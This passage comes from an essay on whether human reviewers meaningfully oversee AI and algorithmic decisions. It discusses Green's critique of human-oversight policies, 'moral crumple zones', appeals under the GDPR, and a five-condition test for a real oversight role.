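This duty would remain even if AI improved greatly. If a model invented only one in every 100,000 cases it cited, a lawyer might reasonably spend less time checking, but she would still be responsible for the invented case.

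### Rules that protect the system

A person who is responsible for errors needs to be able to find them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that, on the available evidence, people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable.

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that flags likely fraud, and critics object that it accuses too many innocent people. The agency replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. That answers the objection only if caseworkers notice the false accusations. If they don't, the promise helps the agency adopt the software without fixing it. When the errors come to light, the vendor can blame the agency for misusing the software's advice, and the agency can blame the caseworker.

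Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the human oversight it proposes. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. In the benefits example, the agency would have to plant false accusations among its test cases and publish how many the caseworkers caught.

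Relins and Birks doubt that a reviewer can check general-purpose AI without redoing its work, and they place a similar burden of proof on the police. They want forces to pause operational use of such AI until there is adequate evidence, and a national body with the independence and authority to produce that evidence.

An approval panel could also become a formality, particularly if it depends on the agency for its information. But its job is easier than the caseworker's, because it has test results and months to judge one system, while she judges thousands of cases one at a time. A harder problem is that general-purpose models change often and have many uses, so the panel would have to decide which changes require a new approval. Green's proposal is also meant for governments. A private legal department has no public to consult, though its directors could demand the same evidence before they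 accept "a lawyer checks it" as a safeguard.

The first flaw Green identifies is also a matter of degree. The measured rates at which reviewers catch errors are often poor, but they vary between tasks, and some methods of review may raise them. His remedy allows for this, because an agency could keep its reviewers if it had good evidence that they catch errors.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", which Naito summarises as a person in the loop who absorbs the responsibility without having meaningful control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and those who chose it.

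The legal department could create one without meaning to. If ten lawyers split the month's 10,000 contracts, each reviews 1,000, of which 40 are wrong. An attentive lawyer catches 32 and misses eight, which cost the company $16,000. Suppose managers then leave only two lawyers to review all the contracts. Even if their catch rate somehow stayed at 80%, each would miss 40 errors a month, costing $80,000. Each lawyer would be approving five times as many faulty contracts as before, though neither had become less careful.

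The Alabama lawyers, by contrast, controlled what they filed and didn't check it, so holding them responsible gives other lawyers a reason to check. Punishing one of the two contract lawyers for her fortieth missed error would mostly lead her colleagues to avoid the job.

### Contest, explanation and redress

Green's criticism assumes that the person is there to catch errors. One reply is that people affected by a decision need more than accuracy. They may also want to hear the reasons for it, contest it and have someone correct it. On this view, a named official is worth having even if she makes no fewer mistakes than the AI, because a refused applicant can question her and hold her accountable.

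The reply identifies a real need, and the GDPR's safeguards reflect it. But an automated process that allows appeals could meet much of that need without involving a person in every decision.

Where the GDPR requires human intervention, an appeal must be able to reach a person. Software can accept an objection, add a missing document and run the case again, but that doesn't meet the requirement. Human review also makes sense in practice because a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

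Explaining a decision depends more on having the right information than on having a person present. SCHUFA had the factors behind OQ's score but withheld them, and a bank employee who saw only the score could not have explained it. Relins and Birks describe how developers of a narrow system, such as a credit score, can vary the inputs to see which ones most affect the result. A language model and the official using it may both be unable to explain accurately why the model gave its answer.

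A company can compensate people automatically, and its liability needn't depend on whether an employee clicked "approve". But redress also requires someone with the power to change the rule that caused the harm. If the AI refuses every applicant who has moved house three times in a year, reversing one refusal won't help the next applicant who has moved that often.

Appeals also let people spend their time on cases where someone has raised a doubt. If 200 suppliers a month appealed the contract AI's decisions, a lawyer could spend half an hour on each appeal and finish in 100 hours, while spending ten minutes on every contract would take almost 1,700 hours.

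Appeals catch only the errors that somebody notices and has a reason to report. A supplier may appeal when the contract AI rejects a good contract, which happens 250 times a month and costs $200 each time, but won't appeal when the AI approves a bad one. Appeals could therefore recover at most $50,000 of the company's $800,000 in losses, although they might matter a great deal to a supplier that would otherwise lose the order. Some people who have been wronged won't know that they can appeal or won't have the time.

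Appeals also come too late for some harms. Someone the police arrest because of a false face match can complain afterwards, but has already spent the night in a cell. The argument for involving a person before the decision is much stronger here than for a loan refusal that a bank can reverse the next day.

### A test for a real oversight role

If a law, a profession or the organisation itself calls for a person, the role should meet five conditions. Article 26 explicitly mentions competence and authority, and its "necessary support" could reasonably include information and time. The logs it requires cover part of the record.

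| Condition | What to ask | Sign of a role in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can she see the material behind the result? | She sees only a score or a summary |
| Time | How long does she have for each case, and how long does a proper check take? | She has two minutes for a 60-page contract |
| Competence | How many planted errors does she catch? | Nobody has tested her |
| Authority | What happened the last time she rejected a result? | A rejection needs a manager's consent, but an approval doesn't |
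| Record | What did she open, decide and change, and why? | The log shows only a click |

A reviewer needs all five, because strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. More time wouldn't help the bank employee who has only a SCHUFA score, because she lacks information. The two lawyers sharing 10,000 contracts don't have enough time, however expert they are. The Alabama lawyers had the first four but failed to use them, which is why the test includes a record.

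A signature is weak evidence that somebody did the work. McClune cites a 404 Media report from September 2026 that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A useful record would show which clauses the lawyer opened, how long she spent, what she changed and why. She could still leave a contract open on her screen while doing something else, so the department would need to compare the record with how well she catches planted errors.

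The record can also protect her. If it shows that she had 5,000 contracts to approve in a month and twice warned her manager that she couldn't read them properly, an investigator has grounds to look at the manager's decision as well as hers. The department would have to keep that record for much longer than Article 26's six-month minimum, because a dispute over a contract can begin years after someone approved it.
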